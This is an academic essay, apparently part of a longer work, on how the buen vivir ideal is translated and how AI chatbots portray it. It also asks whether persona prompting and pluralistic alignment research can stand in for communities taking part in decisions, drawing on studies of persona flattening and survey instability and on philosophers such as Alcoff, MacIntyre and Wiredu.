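*Buen vivir* is Spanish for "good living" and is used for several indigenous phrases. One is *sumak kawsay*, from Kichwa, the Ecuadorian branch of the Quechua languages. *Sumak* means beautiful, full or excellent, and *kawsay* means life. The Aymara phrase *suma qamaña*, from Bolivia, has a stronger sense of living somewhere with others. The anthropologist Xavier Albó translated it as *buen convivir*, "good living together".

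*Fallas epistemológicas en la traducción inglesa del pensamiento decolonial y no-colonial latinoamericano* (Rojas-Lizana, 2021) sets out four principles that an earlier legal study found in the Bolivian version of buen vivir. People belong to a whole that doesn't separate mind from body or humans from nature. Things come in pairs that complete each other. Everything in the world is connected. People give to their community and receive from it. By these principles, a family with a full granary would not be living well if it had exhausted the soil or stayed away from the village's shared work.

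Ecuadorians approved their constitution in a referendum in September 2008. Its preamble commits them to a new way of living together, in harmony with nature, to reach "el buen vivir, el sumak kawsay". Article 71 gives nature, or Pacha Mama, a right to respect for its existence and its life cycles, and Article 72 adds a right to restoration. According to Walsh (2010), in *Development as Buen Vivir*, more than 75 articles cover buen vivir in practical matters such as water, housing and work. Bolivia's constitution of 2009 lists *suma qamaña* among the state's ethical principles. Bolivia added rights of nature in separate laws in 2010 and 2012, so a model that credits them to the constitution makes a checkable mistake.

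### Three readings

In *Seis debates abiertos sobre el sumak kawsay* (2014), the Spanish academics Antonio Luis Hidalgo-Capitán and Ana Patricia Cubillo-Guevara sort the main interpretations into three currents:

- Indigenist writers, such as the Kichwa leader Luis Macas, put self-government and territory first. Many of them regard the spirits of a place as part of the community.
- Socialist writers, several of whom worked for Ecuador's president Rafael Correa, put equality first. They want a strong state to redistribute wealth, and they have less use for spiritual language.
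- Post-development writers, such as the Uruguayan ecologist Eduardo Gudynas and the Ecuadorian economist Alberto Acosta, reject development itself as a goal, including its greener versions. They expect each community to work out its own way of living well.

These readings can raise very different questions about a proposed copper mine. An indigenist might ask whether the people who live on the mountain consent and what the mountain is to them. A socialist might ask whether the profits will pay for clinics. A post-development writer might ask why the country still depends on exporting copper.

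Some of these writers welcome the disagreement. In *Good Life* (2011), an essay for the Latin American news agency ALAI, Gudynas says that no single definition applies to every case. *El laberinto de los discursos del Buen vivir* (2015) suggests that the lack of a strict definition is probably part of the idea's strength.

### Ancestral or recent

Rojas-Lizana holds that this way of thinking was part of Andean life for centuries before the Spanish arrived. She finds its first written expression in the chronicle that Guaman Poma, an Andean nobleman, addressed to the king of Spain in the early seventeenth century.

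Sceptics such as the anthropologist Andreu Viola reply that older accounts of Andean life hardly mention *sumak kawsay* as the name of an ideal. On their view, indigenous organisations and sympathetic intellectuals put it together from the 1990s onwards as an answer to development projects. Foreign aid agencies also helped spread these ideas. For example, the German agency GTZ co-published a 2001 collection containing an essay on *qamaña* by the Aymara sociologist Simón Yampara, which Gudynas (2011) cites in *Buen Vivir*.

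Both sides may be partly right, because some of the practices are older than the name. Andean villagers, for example, exchanged labour long before anyone called it buen vivir. Paulson and Acosta, in *Buen Vivir and Buenos Convivires*, describe old ways of living that people have recently connected under one Spanish term. Global Dialogue, a sociology magazine, describes buen vivir as a hybrid of indigenous concepts and criticism of modernity from within. *El concepto de sumak kawsay*, a paper for Ecuador's foreign ministry, presents the ideal as rebuilding an ethic that once ordered community life, which implies that the ethic had been at least partly lost.

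The date matters most to someone who values the ideal because it is ancestral, and less to a villager who wants clean water and a say over the mine. A model would mislead readers if it described buen vivir as either an unbroken ancient philosophy or a slogan that politicians made up.

### What each translation adds and drops

| Phrase | What it adds | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Buen vivir | One name for several peoples' ideals, and a place in national law | The beauty and fullness in *sumak*, and the sense of a shared home in *qamaña* |
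| Living well | A familiar English phrase, which can also suggest money and comfort | The connection with particular peoples and their political demands |
| Well-being | A condition that surveys can measure | Living as something people do together, and the land they do it on |
| Collective well-being | A group that has this condition | Nature as a holder of rights |

Translators sometimes remove part of a text's meaning. Rojas-Lizana compared the preambles of both constitutions with the English versions published by Oxford University Press. The Bolivian text speaks of "our diversity as beings and cultures", but the English version changes "beings" to "human beings". This narrows the meaning, because the Spanish wording leaves room for animals and perhaps for rivers.

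Some of her other examples are weaker. She objects that the English version of Ecuador's preamble calls people "a part" of nature instead of "part" of it, which she thinks makes them sound separate. Most English readers would notice no difference. She also doesn't assess the translation from Kichwa or Aymara into Spanish, because she knows neither Kichwa nor Aymara.

Ecuador's government then described buen vivir in terms of individual freedom. Its national plan for 2009–2013 defines the ideal partly as the growth of people's "real liberties, opportunities, capacities, and potentialities", in Walsh's translation. Walsh traces this language to the human development approach, which she associates with the economists Amartya Sen and Manfred Max-Neef. She argues that the plan treats buen vivir and development as interchangeable and leaves little room for ways of life that don't centre on the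 individual.

This looks like a clear case of recasting, but the planners could reply that they were applying the ideal rather than replacing it. The plan also mentions reciprocity and harmony with nature, and the socialist reading of buen vivir is as legitimate as the rival readings. As with modernist Buddhism, a model that repeats the socialist reading recasts buen vivir only if it presents that reading as the one everyone holds.

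English-language ethics guides shorten the ideal further. Leslie (2022), in *Don't "research fast and break things"*, a guide for computational social scientists, glosses buen vivir as "living well" or "collective well-being". The guide also refers to "biospheric life", so it doesn't leave nature out entirely. It cites Article 1 of Ecuador's constitution for Pacha Mama's right, which is actually in Article 71. Walsh uses nearly the same gloss, but calls it a rough translation and explains what it leaves out.

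Someone who reads only the gloss learns that buen vivir is about a group of people doing well, much as someone can learn mindfulness without hearing about Buddhism. Nobody has shown that a particular model learned the ideal from guides like this one, but a model that did could change the meaning of buen vivir while repeating its sources accurately.

### A test of three chatbots

Direct tests of what models write about buen vivir seem to be very rare. In the clearest example, *Traducción Epistémica Automatizada*, Rivas (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from Quito in April 2026, using new free accounts. The prompts covered four disputed topics in Ecuadorian politics, including *sumak kawsay*. For each topic, one prompt asked for an explanation, one for a contrast between two frameworks, and one for recommendations. This gave 36 outputs, nine of them on *sumak kawsay*. Rivas ran each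 prompt at least twice and reports that only the wording changed.

All three chatbots competently explained how *sumak kawsay* differs from sustainable development. Claude even described equating the two as the last gesture of colonialism. But when Rivas asked how to turn the ideal into public policy, all three proposed similar measures, such as alternatives to GDP, planning by river basin, participatory budgets and citizens' assemblies. Rivas concludes that the models can quote criticism of the modern state but still reason like its planners. For example, they could write that Amazonian peoples regard the forest as alive, but they never reasoned from the premise that it is alive.

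The gap between explaining and recommending may not be a distortion. Rivas asked for public policies, and states make those largely through budgets and plans. Claude proposed, among other things, indigenous territories with their own legislative and judicial powers. Rivas counts this as the logic of the liberal state, yet Ecuador's constitution provides for indigenous territorial districts, and indigenous organisations have long campaigned for self-government. Without proposals from people who hold the ideal to compare with, it is impossible to tell whether the chatbots' suggestions were unusually bureaucratic. Rivas also analysed the outputs alone, and accepts that what counts as a translation depends on the analyst's own framework.

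A more convincing finding is that the chatbots introduced *sumak kawsay* as an idea from the worldview of Andean peoples but rarely attributed the idea of nature as a resource to a Western worldview. Each label is correct, but applying them unevenly makes the first idea seem local and the second seem like plain fact.

Rivas's test shows how the chatbots describe buen vivir. It doesn't show how they would voice it, because Rivas did not ask them to speak as a Kichwa villager or an Ecuadorian planner. It also doesn't show how often they mention buen vivir unprompted, though when McKenna and Tshuma asked chatbots about development, none mentioned an indigenous idea of prosperity.

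Research on Andean languages has mostly tested translation. *ChatGPT is not a good indigenous translator* (Stap and Araabi, 2023) found GPT-4 poorly suited to translating from Spanish into 11 indigenous languages. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) reported that newer models could translate some Southern Quechua sentences without being shown examples. Current models may do much better. But even a model that translates a Kichwa sentence about *sumak kawsay* perfectly may be unable to explain why a Kichwa speaker would turn down a mine.

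### Two answers about an Amazonian village

Suppose a user asks, "According to buen vivir, how should a village in the Ecuadorian Amazon live?" Here are two invented answers.

- "Our grandparents taught us to take only what the forest gives. We live in harmony with Pachamama, without greed or hurry, and each of us is happy because all of us are."
- "People disagree. Many indigenous leaders say that a village lives well when it controls its own territory. Correa's planners put more weight on schools and clinics. His government promoted buen vivir while it expanded mining and oil drilling, and some villages fought it over that."

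The first answer gets an important part of the ideal right by presenting the forest as a giver rather than a stockpile, which fits Rojas-Lizana's account and the spirit of Article 71. It is also written from within the ideal, a perspective Rivas found missing in the chatbots. But it leaves out territory and the state, and its villagers have no decisions to make and seem never to have wanted a road or a phone.

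The second answer adds the political disputes over buen vivir. Walsh argued in 2010 that Ecuador's new mining law contradicted the ideal. Oil caused a longer dispute. In 2007 Correa offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid about half the oil's value. Little money arrived, and he dropped the plan in 2013. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling there, but most voters in Orellana, the Amazonian province that contains the oilfield, wanted it to continue. The people of the forest therefore don't all hold the view that the first answer attributes to them.

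However, the second answer surveys the literature but barely tells the user how to live. A villager who asked her grandmother the same question would expect practical advice. The answer could also leave the impression that indigenous people are mainly protesters, which is another stereotype.

Whether the first answer is a caricature depends on which supporters of buen vivir it is compared with. Suppose supporters of each reading rate the statement "A mine can never be part of a good life" from 1 to 10. If a reference group averages 3 and a model voicing buen vivir answers 9, the model's gap is 6 points. The table applies the ratio of gaps from the survey comparisons to invented numbers.

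| Whose views count | Their average | Real gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenist | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Post-development | 8 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Socialist | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| All three equally | 7 | 4 | 1.5 |

The same answer is accurate for the first group and exaggerates sixfold for the third. A survey could replace the invented averages with real ones, but it couldn't settle who counts as a holder of the ideal, which is part of what the three groups dispute. Some socialists dismiss the indigenist reading as *pachamamismo*, a mocking word for romantic talk about Mother Earth, while some indigenous leaders say that the government adopted their term and stripped it of its meaning.

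The question is easier to answer if the user or the model says whose buen vivir the answer represents. If the first answer is meant to represent a Kichwa elder whose village opposes a mine, elders from such villages can judge it, and they might find it true but be surprised that it doesn't mention the mine. The same answer would be wrong if it were meant to represent Correa's planning ministry.

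## Whether prompted diversity can stand in for real plurality

A hospital that is rewriting its rules on care for the dying might use a chatbot in three ways. A nurse might ask it what Buddhists think about heavy sedation, so that she can talk to a patient's family. A researcher might have it fill in a questionnaire as two hundred local Buddhists would. The managers might cancel a public meeting because it has already given them a Buddhist, a Muslim and a Catholic opinion on the draft.

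The nurse, the researcher and the managers are all using prompted diversity, the variety that comes from asking one model to speak in different voices. The nurse wants information and the researcher wants a forecast, but the managers are using the model to replace people who would otherwise have had a say. Real plurality consists of living traditions whose holders reason, disagree and change their minds for themselves. Whether a model can stand in for it depends on which of these purposes the model is used for.

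### Three kinds of pluralism

The best-developed case for prompted diversity comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build models that reflect the range of human values instead of an average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three goals:

- Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it.
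- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

An Overton answer to the nurse would cover both the Buddhists who want a clear mind at death and those who put pain relief first. A steerable model could answer as either kind of Buddhist. A distributional model would oppose heavy sedation in 30% of its answers if 30% of Buddhists do.

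Sorensen and colleagues also identify a problem with each goal. Listing every view can create a false balance between strong and weak ones. Broad labels can stereotype the people they describe or hide differences among them. Matching a population's answers requires someone to choose the population. They also cite evidence that standard alignment training may make models less distributionally pluralistic.

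Later work has tried to build such systems. Modular Pluralism combines a general model with smaller models trained for particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to present several defensible views by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism.

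In a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what evidence would show that a model has reached each goal. For Overton pluralism they propose two measures:

coverage = views that the model gives and people hold / views that people hold

validity = views that the model gives and people hold / views that the model gives

As an invented example, suppose Buddhists in a city hold five distinct views on sedation, and a model lists four views, three of which are among the five. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. Without the validity measure, a model could improve its score by making up views that nobody holds.

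For steerable pluralism, the test is whether the persona brings the model closer to real people than its default voice does:

gain = distance from default to people − distance from persona to people

On the statement about putting parents' wishes first, suppose real adherents average 6, the default voice gives 3 and the persona gives 10. The default is off by 3 and the persona by 4, so the gain is 3 − 4 = −1. The persona moved in the right direction but overshot so far that the default was the better estimate.

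A model can also closely match a group's distribution of answers while omitting a minority view. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it omits the view of one person in ten.

Only 29 of the 70 works both stated one of the three goals and compared a model with a definite human population. The four of these that pursued Overton pluralism all compared models with a general population. None measured how well a model covers the views within a country or subgroup, which we would want to know for Buddhists or Confucians.

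All three goals concern what a model outputs. People supply the comparison data, but the definitions don't require giving them a say in any decision. A model that met all three goals would therefore help the nurse and the researcher a great deal, but it would not give the managers a reason to cancel the meeting.

### Informing a reader

The nurse's use is the easiest to defend. People have always learned about other traditions from textbooks and translations, which also simplify. A translator who renders *dukkha* as "suffering" loses part of its meaning. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Gardels argues that no single conception of the good life suits everyone. Yet he contrasts a sovereign Western individual with a Chinese person embedded in the collective, and traces this embeddedness to Confucian, Buddhist and Taoist beliefs together. He admits he is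 risking "reductive essentialism" to keep the piece short.

It would be unfair to hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a decent textbook, and a chatbot has the advantage that users can ask it about what they didn't understand. But a textbook has a named author, reviewers can correct it in public, and libraries stock competing books. A chatbot makes its mistakes in private conversations, and asking again may only produce the same caricature.

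Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation in a model's output is good or bad depending on the task. It is a fault in answers about facts and a virtue in representing people. The nurse's question involves both facts and representation. The answers she gets should all agree about what the first precept forbids, and each should tell her that Buddhists disagree about sedation.

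Refusing to describe a tradition wouldn't make a model neutral, because it would still answer in its default voice. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models readily named the relevant philosophical traditions but reasoned about ethics in broadly similar ways. A nurse who got no Buddhist answer would probably get that shared reasoning instead. This is a strong argument for describing traditions on request, and sometimes unprompted. It supports telling the nurse which Buddhists hold which view and suggesting they ask the family, who may well hold neither view.

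### Simulating members

The researcher needs the answers that two hundred particular people would give, including those who are badly informed, are undecided or disagree with their own temple. Those answers are harder for a model to produce than correct doctrine.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this kind of substitution with 3,200 human participants in the United States. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability, and four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open ones. Members of each group answered open-ended questions for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers told the models to answer from the perspective of that identity and collected 100 answers per question. They checked whether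 the models' answers were closer to the members' own or to the outsiders' imitations.

A language model prompted to speak as a member of a group may imitate how outsiders portray that group. Online text rarely states who wrote it, so when a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the author may well be someone else writing about blind people. When prompted for an opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 produced an answer about not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border, although people with impaired vision have opinions about immigration that don't revolve around their eyesight.

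Wang and colleagues asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, and used six measures and four models to make 24 comparisons for each identity. The model's persona was significantly closer to the outsiders' version than to the group's own in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. So the problem isn't limited to minorities. They suggest that White Americans seldom mention being White, which leaves others to write about it. The effect disappeared on tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive.

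The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, the two GPT models typically used only three of the five possible categories. Raising GPT-4's temperature turned its answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's.

Another part of the study shows that a panel of personas can give varied answers without representing anyone. When the goal was only to get many different answers, personas based on race or gender were never necessary. Random personas with pets and favourite meals did best on three of the four models, and personality types and star signs did well on the fourth.

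These models date from 2023, and the study covered American social groups, not traditions, but the same mechanism could affect traditions. A grandmother who teaches a child to greet every neighbour may never write the word "Ubuntu", and a man who tends his father's grave seldom calls himself a Confucian. Much of the English text that uses these names comes from scholars, journalists and travellers. Models may portray Buddhists better because many Buddhists identify themselves as such in their writing. Testing this would require repeating the study with adherents of these traditions and outsiders.

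Simulations of countries often fail in a different way, by making the countries too similar. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, found that models tend to compress the moral differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries near the middle of almost every scale.

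### How stable the measurements are

Judging how well a model represents a culture requires a way to measure it. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four answer options each, and varied only the presentation. They sometimes reversed the options, which ran from "very important" to "not at all important", and had the models reply sometimes with a number and sometimes with the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Reversing a list of options could therefore change a model's answers by more than typical countries differ.

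Offering a neutral option can change the results even more. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, the model picked it in every comparison.

The researchers also asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a standard cultural prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. On that measure, people from one country were on average a better stand-in for people from another than the models were.

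The ratio probably makes the models look worse than they are. If each country's answers are averages, as the method implies, a single choice will nearly always differ from them. Suppose country A averages 2.4 on a four-point question and country B averages 2.6, a difference of 0.2. A model that picks 3 is 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B, but 3 is a sensible answer, and a real citizen who picked it would be just as far from both averages. This doesn't affect the finding about the order of the options, which is more serious for anyone who relies on a single test.

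### Whether better prompts would help

A defender of simulation can reply that these failures come from prompts with too little detail. "Answer as a Buddhist" gives a model almost no information, and a human actor given only that instruction would also fall back on clichés. There is evidence for this view. Wang and colleagues found that prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually produced answers closer to those of Black Americans than the label "Black man" did. When Khan and colleagues used software to optimise the prompt, the ratio fell from 6.14 to 1.94. A one-page guide improved Buddhist and Taoist advice, and value personas improved estimates for Ghana.

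Most of these prompts work because they contain information from people. The optimised prompt drew on human answers to half the survey questions, and the value personas drew on real respondents. Only the name adds no such information, and it helped less with White personas than with Black ones. A thick prompt therefore extends what group members have already said to a new question. This can be very useful to a researcher, who might interview forty Buddhists and use a model to estimate their answers to ten further questions, though she would still have to do the interviews.

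Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a long list of distinct personas doesn't show how common each one is. Splitting one viewpoint into two personas doubles its weight if all personas count equally, and no weighting can restore a viewpoint that nobody put on the list. A public meeting, by contrast, draws people the organisers had not thought of.

### Taking people's place

The managers' use raises a question that accuracy alone can't settle. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff argues that who is speaking, and to whom, affects what the words mean and do. She gives the example of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over", arguing that her books were making it harder for Native authors to be heard, and she agreed. Her books could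 have had that effect even if they were accurate.

Wang and colleagues give an example from disability. Parents and carers who spoke for autistic people often asked for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Unlike a model, the carers generally knew the people they spoke for.

Alcoff accepts that people may sometimes speak for others, because silence can abandon people and sometimes the powerful will listen only to an outsider. She asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position shapes their words, whether they will answer for what they say, and what effects it will have. A chatbot can't answer for its words, so the hospital managers would have to, and they could hardly do that by pointing to the chatbot.

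Alasdair MacIntyre's account of traditions raises a different difficulty. *After Virtue* (1981) describes a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", which is partly about what the tradition's goods are. On this view, Confucians who argue about filial duty are continuing their tradition, and the argument isn't finished. *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) describes how a tradition can reach a crisis that its existing resources don't resolve. Its adherents may then find new resources, or conclude that a rival tradition explains their failure better than they can.

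A model can summarize earlier stages of that argument and may even generate a good next step. But the Confucian view of filial duty changes only when Confucians are persuaded. MacIntyre leaves room for outsiders, since he thinks a person can learn another tradition as a second first language. A good argument is also good whoever makes it, and a Confucian might well adopt a step that a model generated. Until one does, it remains a proposal to the tradition, and the managers would be treating it as the tradition's answer.

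The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu was concerned with how people think in borrowed concepts. He urged African philosophers trained in English or French to restate philosophical problems in their own languages and see whether the problems still arose. One example is the theory that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. In Akan, the natural way to say both "it is true" and "it is a fact" is that something "is so". The theory then becomes "it is so if it is so", which explains nothing. Wiredu did not assume that the Akan version must be right. The restatement shows only that part of the problem may be specific to English, and a philosopher still has to think it through.

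The hospital's draft might ask whether sedation respects "the patient's autonomy and quality of life". A model can quickly produce a Buddhist opinion on that question, but a Buddhist at the meeting might say it is the wrong question because it leaves out what dying is for. Models can also challenge a question if someone asks them to, but the managers are unlikely to do that.

Wiredu also complained that scholars compared African folk beliefs with Western philosophy and science instead of Western folk beliefs. A chatbot that puts a proverb about Ubuntu beside an argument from Kant makes the same mistake, even if it describes both correctly.

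Members don't always describe their tradition accurately. A temple's spokesman who refuses sedation may tell the hospital that all Buddhists do. Village elders may describe a custom that benefits them as ancient. Nationalists, tourist boards and reformers all simplify their own heritage. But members have to live with the consequences of how their tradition is described, and other members can contradict the spokesman directly. The remedy for a one-sided spokesman is to invite more people, including those he would rather leave out. A model could help the hospital notice who is missing.

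### Four tests of a voice

These arguments suggest four questions to ask of any voice that a model gives to a tradition.

Prompting a model to speak from a tradition may change its wording without changing its reasoning. If a Buddhist voice recommends whatever the default voice would, with a line about impermanence added, it may contain nothing Buddhist. But comparing verdicts isn't enough to tell whether the reasoning has changed. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements differed between languages while the reasoning stayed much the same and was mostly utilitarian. Different reasoning can also lead to the same verdict, as when a monk and a therapist both advise against sending an angry email. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of organisational decisions, found in one domain that models could be about equally accurate while differing greatly in how well they followed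 the intended reasoning. As with Onyx's dilemma, the better test is to change a fact that matters to the tradition. If a new drug relieves pain without clouding the mind, a Buddhist who objected to sedation because it clouds the mind should drop the objection.

A model voicing a tradition should be able to defend more than one position that adherents hold, and give each position its own reasons. A disclaimer that "Buddhists have many views" doesn't show this internal disagreement.

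One test of a prompted voice is whether it holds its position under pressure. An adherent may change her mind when she hears a good argument, but not because someone flatters her or repeats a demand. A model can be consistent in other respects and still give way to such pressure. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model with a reward for the quality of its moral arguments. Its verdicts then varied less when the material was reordered, but it accepted the user's framing more often. It also learned to argue for any of five ethical frameworks in the same confident tone, and became worse at identifying the morals of fables.

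People who live by a tradition should be able to judge how a model voices it, say if the portrayal is wrong, and get it changed or withdrawn.

The table applies these tests to the cases for which there is some evidence, and "none" means that no relevant evidence has turned up.

| Case | Changes verdicts | Shows disagreement | Holds its ground | Answers to adherents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian metaphors for death | None | Fails: 17 of 20 use one image | None | None |
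| Ubuntu | Unclear: scores count themes | None | None | Barely: psychologists rated training text |
| Buddhism and Taoism | Probably: naming them improves advice | None | Partly: a guide helps | Not yet: expert review unfinished |
| Confucianism | None: tests name countries | None | None | None |
| Buen vivir | Unclear: distinctive explanations, conventional policies | None | None | None |

Thirteen of the 20 cells have no evidence, and no case clearly passes any test. The entries for Buddhism and Taoism look best partly because researchers tested those traditions most thoroughly. Confucianism has the emptiest row, despite the amount of research on language models and East Asia.

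The fourth column is almost blank for every tradition. The psychologists whom Forane and colleagues consulted could judge whether a reply was good therapy, but ordinary users had no chance to object to how it presented Ubuntu. Public criticism like McKenna and Tshuma's might influence developers, but they are not obliged to respond.

### What a perfect imitation would still lack

Suppose a future model passes the first three tests. When it answers as a Buddhist, it reaches Buddhist conclusions for Buddhist reasons, argues both sides of the dispute about sedation, and doesn't give up its views when flattered. Informed Buddhists can't tell its answers from those of a learned friend. The nurse could rely on it as much as on any good book, and the researcher could use it to plan her study.

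Even with a perfect forecast of how people would vote, the managers would still lack the vote itself. People who attend a meeting can learn from one another, strike a bargain, reject the options on offer, or hold the hospital to its promises. Wang and colleagues cite a warning that once it is easy to predict how people will vote, letting them decide for themselves will start to look inefficient.

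Accuracy would not last without participation either. Traditions change, sometimes quickly, and a model can reflect a change only after people have argued and written about it. People can also differ from the way they are usually portrayed. A planner who relied on a model's portrayal of forest villagers as harmonious would not have expected Orellana's vote for oil drilling.

Sometimes the people concerned can't take part. A dying patient may be unconscious, and the Ubuntu community, as Ramose describes it, includes the dead and the unborn. Somebody has to speak for them, and a well-informed model might help. But a relative who speaks for a patient has to answer to the rest of the family afterwards. If the hospital uses a model, a person still has to be responsible for accepting its output.

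The fourth test is also harder to apply than the others, because adherents disagree about who belongs. If the hospital asks the temple committee, it may miss Buddhists who have left the temple or were never welcome there. Passing is therefore a matter of degree, and it requires that people continue to have a way to complain.

### Communities as authors

Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal for "positive alignment" tries to give communities such a role. They argue that no company or government could write a complete account of human flourishing, because much of the relevant knowledge is local and people weigh goods differently. They think a central attempt would become paternalistic or authoritarian. They propose "polycentric governance", in which many institutions shape how models behave.

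A local community or profession could form a cooperative, discuss its norms and turn them into a "wrapper", a layer that adjusts a general model for its members. Dissatisfied members could leave, or copy the wrapper and change it. Other organisations would sell or give away their own wrappers, so a parent could choose one made by an educational charity. Independent auditors would check whether a model upholds the values claimed for its wrapper.

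Community control answers the fourth test better than any list of personas. A Buddhist association that wrote the hospital's Buddhist guide could later correct it, or withdraw it if the hospital misused it. A Kichwa organisation could decide that some knowledge should not go into a model.

There is little evidence yet about how well such arrangements would work, and Laukkonen and colleagues say that few have operated at scale. Their clearest precedent is a project in which a demographically representative group of about a thousand people helped write principles for an Anthropic model. The resulting model was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI has also surveyed more than a thousand people and changed some of its rules in response, though it rejected other suggestions. Both companies kept the final decision. A representative sample also includes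 few members of a small tradition. If 1% of a population is Buddhist, a sample of a thousand includes about ten Buddhists, too few to show how Buddhists disagree.

The design also has a built-in conception of the good life. Laukkonen and colleagues want flourishing to be "user-authored" and an expression of human agency, and they look for values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism. That suits someone who regards her way of life as something she has chosen. But Menkiti's elder did not choose his obligations, and a Confucian may think that a daughter who tries to choose new duties has misunderstood what duties are. The institutions could therefore recast a tradition even if its wrapper described it perfectly. Laukkonen and colleagues partly concede this when they write that no approach to alignment can take "a view from nowhere". In their defence, a system that gave people no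 way to leave would be worse for anyone whose family or temple mistreats them.

Leaving can also harm traditions. If MacIntyre is right, a tradition lives through continued argument among its people. When every faction can copy the wrapper and leave, each may end up with a model that agrees with it. Money also matters, because a large church can pay engineers and auditors, while a village on the Napo River probably can't. A wrapper would also be built on a general model, and Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that what a model learns in pretraining can override later adjustments.

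They also suggest that models could help people deliberate together, without a wrapper or a claim to speak for anyone. At the hospital's meeting, a model could translate for a Vietnamese grandmother and explain the draft rules in plain language, and her grandson could interrupt when it mistranslated her.
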